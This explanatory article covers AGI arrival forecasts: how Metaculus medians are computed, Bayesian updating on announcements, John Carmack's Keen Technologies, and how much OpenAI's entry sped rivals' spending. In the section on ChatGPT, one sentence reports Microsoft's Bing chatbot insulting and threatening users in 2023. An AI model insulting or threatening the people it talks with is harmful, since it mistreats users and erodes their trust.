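# AGI arrival dates, expert announcements, and the claim that one breakthrough could halve the wait

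## What an AGI date is and how an announcement can change it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, but AI researchers, company heads and forecasters have published estimates of its arrival for years. These estimates keep changing, often, it seems, because a prominent person has said something. John Carmack, the programmer best known for the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, turned to AGI research in 2019. Other technologists have announced a new technique, or said that they now expect AGI much sooner than they used to. A company might also announce a delay in training its next model, which should move estimates later if it changes them at all. Whether an announcement should change a forecast depends on the original forecast and on how the announcement is connected to the arrival of AGI.

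### One date, many possible years

A forecaster who answers "2035" is usually summarizing a probability distribution, with a small chance of AGI arriving next year, a slightly larger chance the year after, and typically a long tail of late dates. The standard summary is the median date, by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The timeline is the number of years from the day of the forecast to the median date, so halving it could mean going from 20 years to 10.

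In the second half of 2026, the median date for the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, was 8 November 2030, a timeline of about four years. The median had been February 2033 in the middle of the year, so a median is of little use without the date it was recorded. The forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive before late March 2028 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after October 2036. A headline about "AGI in 2030" would report the median fairly but leave out the 25% chance of waiting roughly a decade or longer.

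A forecast can also change without moving its median. Suppose a forecaster with a 20-year timeline hears of a new technique and raises the chance of AGI within three years from 5% to 10%, taking the extra five points from years four to ten. The median stays the same, but the change matters a great deal to anyone planning for the next three years. The number of years needed to halve a timeline also depends on its starting length. Taking ten years off a 50-year timeline shortens it by one-fifth, while the Metaculus crowd of late 2026 could halve its timeline by moving its forecast two years earlier.

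### Dates for different things

The Metaculus date answers a question from Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The criteria also appear in Manifold's market of the same title, on a site where people bet play money. A single system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges, who can send text, images and audio, try hard to unmask it as a machine;
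- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from ordinary instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI with the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten components, each worth a tenth of the score, and gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a score of 57%. Long-term memory storage was among the worst gaps in the systems examined. The definition has no model car task, so a system with an excellent memory and clumsy robotics could meet it years before meeting Barnett's criteria. A dexterous system with a poor memory might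 meet Barnett's criteria first.

So two people can agree about everything that will happen in the next decade and still publish very different dates. *Barnettian AGI*, an essay on the competing definitions, gives the extreme example of one person who thinks Gato, a 2022 model from Google's DeepMind laboratory, was already a general intelligence, and another who thinks no machine will ever count as one, whatever it can do. Their practical predictions for the next few years may be identical.

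Wording alone can shift a date by decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance within 45 years, but gave the full automation of labor a 50% chance within 122 years. The 77-year gap is hard to explain. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, makes the same criticism of a later round of the survey in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, because occupations are just bundles of tasks. Perhaps the respondents pictured jobs that people would keep for social reasons, such as the priesthood, or perhaps they gave the question little thought.

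80,000 Hours also argues that the Metaculus criteria are too strict in one way and too lenient in another. They include robotics, which makes them too strict for a reader who mainly wants to know when AI can do remote office work. But a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to carry out a long project or come up with a new scientific idea. Metaculus also has an easier question, about a "weakly general" system. In the second half of 2026, the median answer to that question was September 2027, three years earlier than for the harder one, so "the Metaculus AGI date" is ambiguous unless the question is specified.

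### Who produces the dates

Some dates come from individuals, and the ones that make news come mostly from people who run AI companies. They see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have products to sell and often leave AGI undefined.

The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. That is the year when the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, which may differ from the typical respondent's answer. If half of a group is sure that AGI will arrive by 2035 and the other half is sure that it will take centuries, the average curve reaches 50% in 2035 and then stays flat, so one person changing sides could move the median by centuries. Real respondents are less certain than that, but when a group is divided, small changes in opinion can still move the median a lot.

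Panels are smaller, and their organizers choose the members, often for a record of accuracy. In 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, another group of very successful forecasters, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, both groups used the Metaculus definition, so the 18-year gap can't be due to different definitions. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which must account for some of the gap. Samotsvety's members had also thought about AI much more than the superforecasters had, and may have taken part because they already took it seriously.

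Crowd forecasts are open to anyone with an account. On Metaculus, each user answers a date question by using sliders to draw a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus then takes each person's latest prediction, orders these from oldest to newest, and weights the nth in proportion to e^√n, so newer predictions count more.

That formula gives recent predictions much more weight than older ones. With 1,900 predictions standing, about as many as Barnett's question has attracted, the newest 60 or so carry half of the total weight. If all 60 put AGI before 2030, the median will be before 2030 whatever the other 1,840 people think. Metaculus intends something like this, since it wants the median to respond when opinion changes, even if many old users never log in again. The drawback is that a burst of visitors after a big announcement can shift the median although nobody has changed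 their mind. Even a user who only reaffirms an old forecast has it counted as new. This may help explain the sharp fall of spring 2022.

Metaculus automatically withdraws stale predictions, by default after a tenth of a question's lifetime. Barnett's question closes in December 2199, so a tenth is almost 18 years. In practice, old predictions lose influence through the weights instead.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, expect Metaculus forecasts to react more slowly than financial markets because no money changes hands on Metaculus. So a median forecast that has not moved a week after some news is weak evidence that the news was unimportant.

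### News as evidence and news as a cause

Suppose a laboratory publishes a result showing outsiders that a known method works better than they had thought. The announcement gives them evidence that AGI is closer than they believed, but it changes only their beliefs, because AGI was already that close. Now suppose a company hires a thousand good researchers and the whole field speeds up. AGI then arrives sooner, and would do so even if the company had kept the hiring secret.

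People often confuse an announcement as a cause with an announcement as evidence, and the two need different checks. Checking a cause means asking how much of the world's progress depends on this actor, and whether somebody else would have done the same thing a few months later. Checking evidence means asking whether the person would have made the statement anyway. Andrews and Farboodi treat model releases as evidence. They hypothesize that people learn from a release how fast AI is advancing, as well as what the new model can do.

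The two effects can work in opposite directions. When a company postpones a training run, the postponement itself delays AGI a little, but outsiders may forecast an earlier date because they conclude that the company must have seen something alarming.

### How far a statement should move a forecast

The evidence route has exact arithmetic. Take a forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, which in odds is 30 to 70. A well-known researcher then says in public that AGI is close. What the forecaster needs is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable that statement is if AGI really is less than ten years away than if it is not. Say the researcher would speak up with 20% probability in the first case and 10% in the second. The ratio is 2, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

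new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

With a ratio of 2, odds of 30 to 70 become 60 to 70, a probability of 46%. If the ratio is only 1.1, because the researcher would have said much the same in either case, the odds become 33 to 70. The interview then raises the probability only from 30% to 32%, which is too small a change to matter for most purposes.

If the chance of AGI is the same every year, a 30% chance within ten years works out at about 3.5% a year, with the median a little over 19 years away. To bring the median down to ten years, an announcement would have to raise the 30% to 50%. That takes a likelihood ratio of 2.33, meaning the announcement must be 2.33 times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it will not. This is a lot to expect of a press release, because a founder who is raising money or recruiting staff has reasons to call AGI close whether it is or not.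 The stronger those reasons are, the nearer the ratio gets to 1. It probably should not fall all the way to 1, since 80,000 Hours acknowledges the incentive to hype but still counts company leaders among those who have been most right about recent progress.

Several statements can shift a forecast more than one can, provided that they are independent. Two statements with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise the forecaster's probability from 30% to 63%. But if both speakers are relying on the same demonstration, the second statement adds very little, and multiplying by its ratio as well counts the demonstration twice.

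### Why expected moves cancel

The same forecaster also learns something when the researcher stays silent. Silence has a probability of 80% if AGI is near and 90% if it is far, so it lowers the 30% to just under 28%. Before anything happens, the forecaster should expect a statement with 13% probability and silence with 87%. Weighting the two results gives

0.13 × 46% + 0.87 × 28% ≈ 30%

which is where the forecaster started. This is no accident of the numbers. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) states the general rule: the expected posterior probability, meaning the average of the beliefs one might hold after seeing the evidence, equals the prior probability, the belief one holds now. Merely thinking about what might happen supplies no new information. On the rationality forum LessWrong the rule goes by the name of *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and the entry there draws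 out the pattern in the example, a small chance of a big move one way against a large chance of a small move the other way. It follows that a consistent forecaster cannot expect to move in a known direction. Anyone who is confident of having an earlier date next year should adopt an earlier date today.

The rule bites hardest on hopes for a breakthrough. Suppose that the expected wait for AGI, in the sense of the mean, is 20 years, that a certain breakthrough would cut it to 10, and that the breakthrough is as likely as not. The 20 years must then be the average of the wait with the breakthrough and the wait without it:

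20 = ½ × 10 + ½ × 30

A forecaster might expect AGI in 20 years and give even odds to a breakthrough that would cut the wait to 10. If the breakthrough fails to appear, the expected wait has to lengthen to 30 years. A forecaster who would stay at 20 in that case should already be estimating 15. This holds whether the breakthrough would cause AGI to come sooner or merely reveal that it was near.

If a breakthrough that would halve the wait has a one-in-ten chance of happening, its absence lengthens the expected wait only from 20 years to about 21. The evidence that it isn't coming builds up gradually, and nobody announces it, so a forecaster who revises only after announcements will drift toward dates that are too early.

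The rule applies to probabilities and means, but a median date can move in a predictable direction without any mistake. If the chance of AGI is a steady 3.5% per year, the median is still 19 years away after each year without AGI, so the median date moves a year later. The 3.5% chance that AGI would have arrived during that year balances this shift.

A long run of revisions in one direction also doesn't prove that forecasters were careless. The Metaculus median was about 50 years away in 2020 and fell sharply over the next few years, then rose by two years in the year to February 2026. If AGI is close, most new evidence will point that way, and a perfectly consistent forecaster will repeatedly revise toward it. The forecaster would be at fault if they could have predicted the next revision.

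## John Carmack's move into AGI research, 2019 to 2026

John Carmack announced in November 2019 that he would work on AGI, without claiming to know how to build it. In a passage quoted in Willison's *4 posts tagged “john-carmack”*, he wrote that he had wondered how he would fare with a problem whose solution "really isn't in sight", and wanted to try one before he got too old. He thought AGI was possible and enormously valuable, and that he had a "non-negligible chance of making a difference", so he concluded that he should work on it "by a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic".

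In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. Anyone who decides by multiplying probabilities by payoffs will hand it over if the reward is big enough, however implausible the promise. Carmack later put his own chance of success at "a couple percent", with trillions of dollars at stake, which is more of an ordinary long shot. His argument depends on a small chance of a large prize, not on AGI being near.

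### From a reading list to a robot

In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an early 2023 interview, Carmack says he knew only the basics of machine learning when he became interested. He spent a week rebuilding them from scratch, then went to a conference where Sam Altman and other leaders of OpenAI tried to hire him. He stayed independent but asked Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, what to read. Sutskever gave him about 40 papers, and Carmack worked through them all.

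Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million in August 2022, and that December he gave up his remaining role in virtual reality at Meta. He told an interviewer that about half a dozen insights were still missing for AGI. He thought that deep learning would supply the tools, but that nobody knew how to combine the different kinds of machine learning the way a human mind does. He had a couple of candidate insights and wanted to find them all before spending $100 million of other people's money on computers.

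In the interview, Carmack also made his best-known forecast, a 60% chance of "clear signs of life" by 2030. He meant a program that most people recognize as intelligent, conscious and roughly on our level, though perhaps with little economic effect at first. The forecast was for the whole field, but the accompanying profile, Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail*, gives a 60% chance that "the effort" will have initial success by 2030, which sounds like a forecast for Keen. Carmack put his own chances at a couple of percent and said the investors' $20 million bet probably wouldn't pay off.

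In September 2023 Carmack announced a partnership with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Amii, the Alberta institute that Sutton advises, says in *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) that they aim for a "genuine AI prototype by 2030". Thubron, in *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*, quotes Carmack as expecting "something really big and important" to be publicly visible in six to eight years. That put his estimate at 2029 to 2031, little changed since 2019.

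Carmack showed Keen's research at a conference in 2025. His robot plays a real Atari console, using a camera to see the screen and motors to work the joystick. According to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he argued that AI researchers have become too comfortable with turn-based simulations, which pause while the program chooses an action. *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*, from Notes by Lex, describes his team as six people who had chosen not to build on pre-trained language models.

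*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished system, which costs less than $1,000 to build. It takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to the screen, close to human reaction time, but this excludes the time a neural network would need to choose an action. The program learned six games, including *Pong*, with five and a half hours of play per run. When the team moved trained programs to a second robot of the same design, scores fell in all six games. In *Pong*, the paddle moved in the right direction but narrowly missed the ball. In two games, the team let the program keep learning on the new robot, and it improved.

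This is useful engineering, and it supports Carmack's view that a robot should keep learning after it leaves the laboratory. But it doesn't look like one of the six insights. The learning program is a modified version of standard methods, and the first experiment tested whether existing algorithms would work on the robot.

On 13 July 2026, Sutton and Khurram Javed, the paper's first author, said they were leaving Keen to start their own company, Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton praised Carmack but called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. There seems to be no later public news of Keen. As of late 2026, the company has a working robot platform but has lost its most famous researcher, and it has about four years left to reach its 2030 target.

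### What forecasters did at the time

No public record shows that any of these events changed a crowd forecast or a named forecaster's estimate. Hardly any such forecasts existed in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened two months after Carmack's announcement, and Barnett's harder question opened seven months after that. On LessWrong, the commenters in *John Carmack working on AGI* wondered who he would work with and whether he should use the term "Pascal's mugging", since one of them said it describes something you should never do. None of them gave a date for AGI, before or after the announcement.

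AGI forecasts changed a lot around the time of Keen's $20 million funding round in August 2022. In mid-2023 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a Metaculus median of October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. The sharp fall in spring 2022 came before Keen had raised any money, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a far more plausible cause of any later fall than Keen's funding.

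In January 2023, a month after Carmack left Meta, the forecasting group Samotsvety revised its AGI dates. The group met because Epoch AI, a research organization, had asked for an update to use in a literature review (Samotsvety, 2023).

Sutton's arrival did not visibly change the Metaculus median either. It was in 2031 shortly before he arrived and still in 2031 at the end of 2024. In the year to February 2026, during which Carmack showed his robot, the median date became about two years later. There is no evidence that forecasters had Carmack's talk in mind, although Barnett's criteria include robotics and Carmack had offered the robot as a "reality check" for people expecting embodied AGI soon.

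If anything, Sutton's departure should have moved forecast AGI dates later, since he left complaining that the field's methods were weak. Two weeks afterward, the Metaculus median was November 2030, more than two years earlier than it was around mid-year. By November or December 2026, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030.

### How much time one entrant saves

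Forecasters might have been wrong to ignore Carmack, and a simple model can help estimate how much difference he could have made. Suppose that AGI needs one discovery, and that everyone now working on AGI has a combined chance R of making that discovery each year. If R stays constant, the expected wait is 1/R years, so a rate of 5% a year gives 20 years.

Now a new company joins and adds a share s of the existing rate. The total becomes R(1+s), and

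new expected wait = 1 / (R(1+s))

| Entrant's rate, as a share of everyone else's | Expected wait | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 years | none |
| 1% | 19.8 years | about 10 weeks |
| 5% | 19.0 years | about 11 months |
| 25% | 16 years | 4 years |
| 100% | 10 years | 10 years |

To halve the wait, the newcomer has to be as productive as everyone else in the world combined. The median wait falls by the same percentage as the expected wait, because in this model the median is always about 69% of the expected wait.

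The fraction of the wait that the entrant saves, s/(1+s), is also the probability that the entrant makes the discovery first. Carmack's couple of percent therefore means saving a couple of percent of 20 years, or about five months. EMARKETER's *Startup Keen Technologies raises $20M to advance controversial AGI* counts Keen among an estimated 72 AGI projects worldwide. If all 72 were equally likely to win, Keen would save a little over three months.

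In a question about who will develop AGI first, listed alongside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, forecasters gave Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI a combined 81% and "Other" 10.5%. If Keen accounted for all of "Other", its work would shorten the wait for AGI by about two years. That is a generous upper limit, because "Other" also includes every other small or unknown developer.

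Misreading the 60% figure as the chance that Keen alone would reach AGI within eight years would cut the expected wait from 20 years to about six. On that reading, Keen's rate would be about 11% a year, more than double the 5% assumed for everyone else.

### Six insights instead of one

Carmack thought that about six insights were missing. If they must come in sequence and the field needs 20 years in all, each takes an average of three years and four months. An entrant with a 1% share at every stage shortens each stage by 1%, so the total saving is still ten weeks.

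The chance of contributing something rises much faster. With a 5% share, the entrant has about a one-in-four chance of being first to at least one of the six insights, but still saves only eleven months on average. Carmack told Thubron's readers to expect a chapter about Keen in future textbooks on AGI. He could be right even if Keen has little effect on when AGI arrives.

An entrant could also arrive with one of the six insights already in hand. If the insights must come in sequence, this removes one stage and saves three years and four months, so arriving with three would halve the wait. If researchers can look for all six at once, the wait lasts until the slowest is found, and an insight that arrives early may sit unused. In that case, with equal rates of discovery and the same 20-year total, starting with one insight saves about 16 months, and starting with three saves only five years.

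The number six is itself a guess. Epoch AI's comparison of five timeline models includes one based on counting insights, which gives an 8% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 and a median date after the year 3000. The reviewer gave that model 3% of the total weight, so apparently few people would base a forecast on counting insights.

### Rivals and duplicated work

The formula assumes that everyone else carries on as before. Economists dropped that assumption decades ago in models of patent races, where several firms pursue one invention and only the first gets the prize. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for its research up front. An extra competitor makes each firm less likely to win, so each invests less, but the total discovery rate still rises. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) instead let firms pay for research as they go and stop when somebody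 wins. An extra competitor then makes the others work harder, because a slow firm is more likely to lose the prize.

AI companies have both kinds of cost, since they buy data centers in advance but can expand or shrink a research program from month to month. So we can't predict from theory alone which way they would respond to an entrant. If they change their effort by a fraction e, the total rate becomes R(1+e+s), so a newcomer with a 1% share would halve the wait only if e were 99%. Nobody seems to have reacted that strongly to Keen. Thubron contrasts Keen's $20 million with the more than $13 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI. OpenAI, which entered in 2015, is a much better candidate for an entrant that provoked its rivals.

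The formula also assumes the entrant's work is new. If half of what Keen tries is already under way elsewhere, a 1% share saves five weeks instead of ten. The time saved also depends on whether the people are new to the field. Carmack came from virtual reality, so he added to the field's effort, although he might otherwise have taken the job at OpenAI. Sutton had worked on reinforcement learning for decades and kept his university post while at Keen. When he and Javed left for Oak Lab, Keen's share of the world's effort fell, but the total probably didn't.

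Keen has published its code and building instructions, which makes it more likely to speed up AGI research. An insight helps researchers find the next one sooner only if other people learn of it. Carmack also said that the big companies could reproduce each other's work within a couple of months. But if rivals can copy a result that quickly, some of them may have been close to finding it themselves.

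That possibility is the most serious problem for the formula. The time an entrant saves is the chance of being first multiplied by how long everyone else would have taken to catch up. With a constant discovery rate, the others are always 20 years away on average, even on the day the entrant succeeds. In practice, discoveries tend to come when the necessary tools and ideas are available, and many people get access to these at once. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton drew on 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber found two discoverers in 179 of these cases and three in another 51.

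Merton's collection can't show how common simultaneous discovery is, because he was looking for examples of it. But if the runner-up would have needed two more years instead of 20, Carmack's 2% chance saves about two weeks on average instead of five months.

### Reasons to expect a larger effect

Carmack has a good claim to being far more productive than his colleagues. He says that 3D gaming would have arrived years later without him. He expects the code for AGI to be short enough for one person to write, perhaps a few tens of thousands of lines. He bases this on his estimate that the part of human DNA that specifies the brain comes to about 40 megabytes.

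But a program can be short and still be very hard to find, and it is hard for any individual to match the productivity of the whole field. If 10,000 researchers are working toward AGI and Carmack is worth 100 of them, he has a 1% share and saves ten weeks. Merton found that Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, which he shared with a total of 30 other scientists. Kelvin did the work of many people, which fits Merton's view of genius, but the others would have made the discoveries without him.

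The argument from neglected approaches is stronger. Carmack complained of "groupthink" among the major laboratories and described himself as a random test point in a part of the search space they were ignoring. Sutton makes a similar case in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he says large language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He argues that the world is too complex for any system to learn in advance, so a system has to keep learning as it goes.

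Suppose there is a 90% chance that the mainstream approach works, with an expected wait of 11 years, and a 10% chance that it is a dead end, with an expected wait of 100 years. The overall expected wait is about 20 years. If an entrant doubles the rate of progress on the neglected alternative, the 100-year wait falls to 50 and the overall expected wait falls to about 15. That is a large reduction for a small company to achieve, and a calculation based on its share of the whole field would miss it. The median wait, however, falls only from 8.7 years to 8.5, or about ten weeks, because the entrant helps only in the unlikely case that the mainstream approach fails.

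A neglected approach can be well worth funding and still have almost no effect on the usual headline date for AGI. It is also doubtful that Keen doubled anything, since Sutton was already pursuing this line of research in Alberta. As crowd forecasts moved earlier during 2026, forecasters presumably became less worried that mainstream research was at a dead end.

Finally, even if Carmack's own work made little difference to the date, his decision to pursue AGI is weak evidence that it was close. Able people with plenty of options don't often spend a decade on a hopeless problem, but in 2019 he said he was attracted by a problem with no solution in sight, and that a small chance would be enough to justify the attempt. He would probably have made much the same announcement if AGI had been 50 years away, so the likelihood ratio can't be much above 1. His investors' money is weak evidence for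 the same reason. Bryan Chambers of Capital Factory, one of the firms that funded Keen, told Dallas Innovates that with a founder like Carmack "it's shots on goal that matter".

Carmack's statements in 2023 are better evidence than his entry into the field. Around 2019 he had put the chance of seeing signs of life in AGI by 2030 at 50%. If the chance per year were constant, three years without any should have lowered this to about 40%, because less time remained, but he raised it to 60%. That difference implies a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so what he learned in those years must have impressed him. Much of it was public, though, including the papers on Sutskever's list and the image generators that OpenAI, Google and Facebook released within months of each other. A forecaster who had already taken these into account should have changed their own estimate much less after hearing Carmack's.

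## OpenAI's entry and its rivals' response, 2015 to 2023

Like Keen, OpenAI started with famous backers and no known route to AGI, but its rivals reacted to it much more strongly. Within eight years, Google had merged its two main AI research groups to move faster. As of late 2026, there is still no agreement on how much sooner AGI will arrive because of OpenAI.

### From a pledge to a product

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit laboratory that would publish its research and share any patents. Its donors, who included Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud division, committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. Fortune (2015) noted that the research director, Ilya Sutskever, had come from Google. The announcement called the arrival of human-level AI "hard to predict", gave no date for it, and did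 not mention language models.

Within a few years, OpenAI's main focus was language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, from 2020, had almost the same design but 175 billion parameters, and it could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples.

Google published the underlying design, the transformer, in 2017. In Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, Google's co-founder admits that the company "underinvested" after that paper and was too scared to release a chatbot that might say dumb things. He says OpenAI "ran with it".

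OpenAI also worked on training with human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which applied this training to an improved version of GPT-3 and let anyone type questions into a free web page. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

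### What Google and Microsoft did

Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* that December that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to build AI products before a conference in May. Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that the company had also asked its founders for help. According to The Decoder's summary of press reports, Google planned more than 20 AI products for 2023 and wanted generative AI in every service with over a billion users.

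On 20 April 2023 Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, the head of the new unit, told staff in a note that the merger would get them to their goal faster (Google DeepMind, 2023). The note doesn't mention OpenAI, but *Playing catch up in A.I* (Alba and Love, 2023) presented the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind.

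Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, according to RCPmag's *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (2023). On 23 January 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a third, "multibillion dollar" investment and more supercomputers for OpenAI's research. It did not disclose the sum, but GeekWire cites a Bloomberg report of $10 billion over several years. The deal came less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the two companies had presumably been negotiating for longer than that, so ChatGPT may not have prompted the investment, and GPT-3 is a better candidate.

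Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in 2023, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Fortune, 2025). In December 2025, Altman declared his own code red over Google's Gemini models (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*).

Parts of Google's response may have slowed AGI research. A researcher whom Google moves to a product team has less time for new ideas, and commercial rivals have good reasons to publish less. OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in March 2023. But the extra money probably sped up research more than these changes slowed it.

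### How much spending grew

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly data centers and their equipment, according to company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), nine times what the four companies together spent in 2015.

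ChatGPT does not explain all of this growth, because spending was already rising quickly before its launch. John Dinsdale, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, says growth has been "particularly strong" since then. According to a chart on the data site Voronoi, the four companies' spending rose from $23.8 billion in 2015 to $94.2 billion in 2020, or about 32% a year. The table extends that rate to 2026 and compares it with actual spending. The actual figures for 2022 and 2025 come from another Voronoi chart and also include the software company Oracle.

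| Year | Actual spending | Spending if 32% growth had continued from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $162 billion | $163 billion |
| 2024 | $224 billion | $283 billion |
| 2025 | $448 billion | $373 billion |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (guidance) | $491 billion |

Two years after ChatGPT's release, total spending was still below the old trend, but the 2026 figure is about 50% above it. At the old growth rate, the companies would have reached that level about a year and a half later. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars* puts recent growth at about 70% a year.

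This comparison could understate the change, because the totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Silicon Canals cites an estimate that about 75% of the 2026 spending, or roughly $540 billion, will go to AI. If a quarter of the 2022 spending went to AI, which is only a guess, AI spending has risen about 13-fold while the total has risen less than fivefold. The old trend might also have slowed without AI, since few industries can grow by 32% a year for long.

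Rivalry helps explain why the companies keep investing. Pichai has said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". An executive who believes this will match a competitor's spending before knowing whether it pays.

### Would someone else have done it?

The case that OpenAI had a large effect starts with Google, which had the transformer, the money and the computers but, by Brin's account, didn't scale up. Few other organizations could have paid for a GPT-3, and fewer would have done so before anyone knew it would work. One critic of OpenAI estimated in 2023 that without it, the world would have needed another three to seven years to develop something like ChatGPT, but admitted that this was "eyeballing".

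Google had been building chatbots for years. It presented one named Meena in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3, and in 2022 a later chatbot, LaMDA, convinced one of Google's engineers that it was sentient. Grant and Metz thought that LaMDA could rival ChatGPT. Google also had PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3, but had not released it as a product. Pichai told an audience in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line", although NDTV also quotes him as saying that the chatbot still had a lot of issues.

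These arguments partly concern different scenarios. Pichai was imagining a world without ChatGPT, in which Google had already had two years to study GPT-3. LaMDA and PaLM both came after GPT-3 and may have been influenced by it. So a few months is a reasonable guess for how long Google would have taken to release a chatbot if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, but it is little help in estimating how long Google would have taken if OpenAI had never existed.

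Anthropic and DeepMind were also using human feedback by 2022, but this is also weak evidence of independent discovery, because former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic and Geoffrey Irving had worked on human feedback at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind.

### Estimates of the time saved

Paul Christiano led much of OpenAI's early work on human feedback and left in 2021. In 2023 he offered a "wild" guess that his own work there had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He was defending his own career, but he gave reasons. He argued that other people would have adopted human feedback once it mattered commercially, and that ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have made ChatGPT about as popular. In his view, ChatGPT surprised people mainly because they hadn't noticed how good language models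 had become, and they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

A critic replied that human feedback had made ChatGPT fit to sell. Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users in February 2023, which seemed to support the critic because outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. Others blamed poor training data, and the exchange didn't settle the matter.

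The critic also estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment. Christiano at first thought this was far too high, arguing that if every important event had such a large effect, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in investment. He later noticed a flaw in this argument, which is that independent effects partly cancel out. If 100 events each move investment by $10 billion, up or down at random, they typically move the total by only √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion.

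They came closer once the critic explained that the $10 billion was part of a total of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%. Christiano thought that this might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. A simple formula gives a similar answer. If spending grows by a fraction g each year, a lasting increase of a fraction x brings every later level of spending forward by

years gained = ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g)

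With funding growing 72% a year, an extra 2% means it reaches a given level about two weeks sooner, and an extra 5% about five weeks sooner. The gain for AGI should be smaller, since research needs more than money.

| If the world had lacked | Estimated delay | Delay to |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI | a few days | powerful AI |
| the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks (Christiano) | AGI |
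| the release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks (his critic) | AGI |
| the release of ChatGPT | a few months (Pichai) | a Google chatbot |
| OpenAI | 3–7 years (another critic) | something like ChatGPT |

Christiano's critic estimated a longer delay by assuming that the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment does, and by allowing a small chance that ChatGPT had started a much more serious race.

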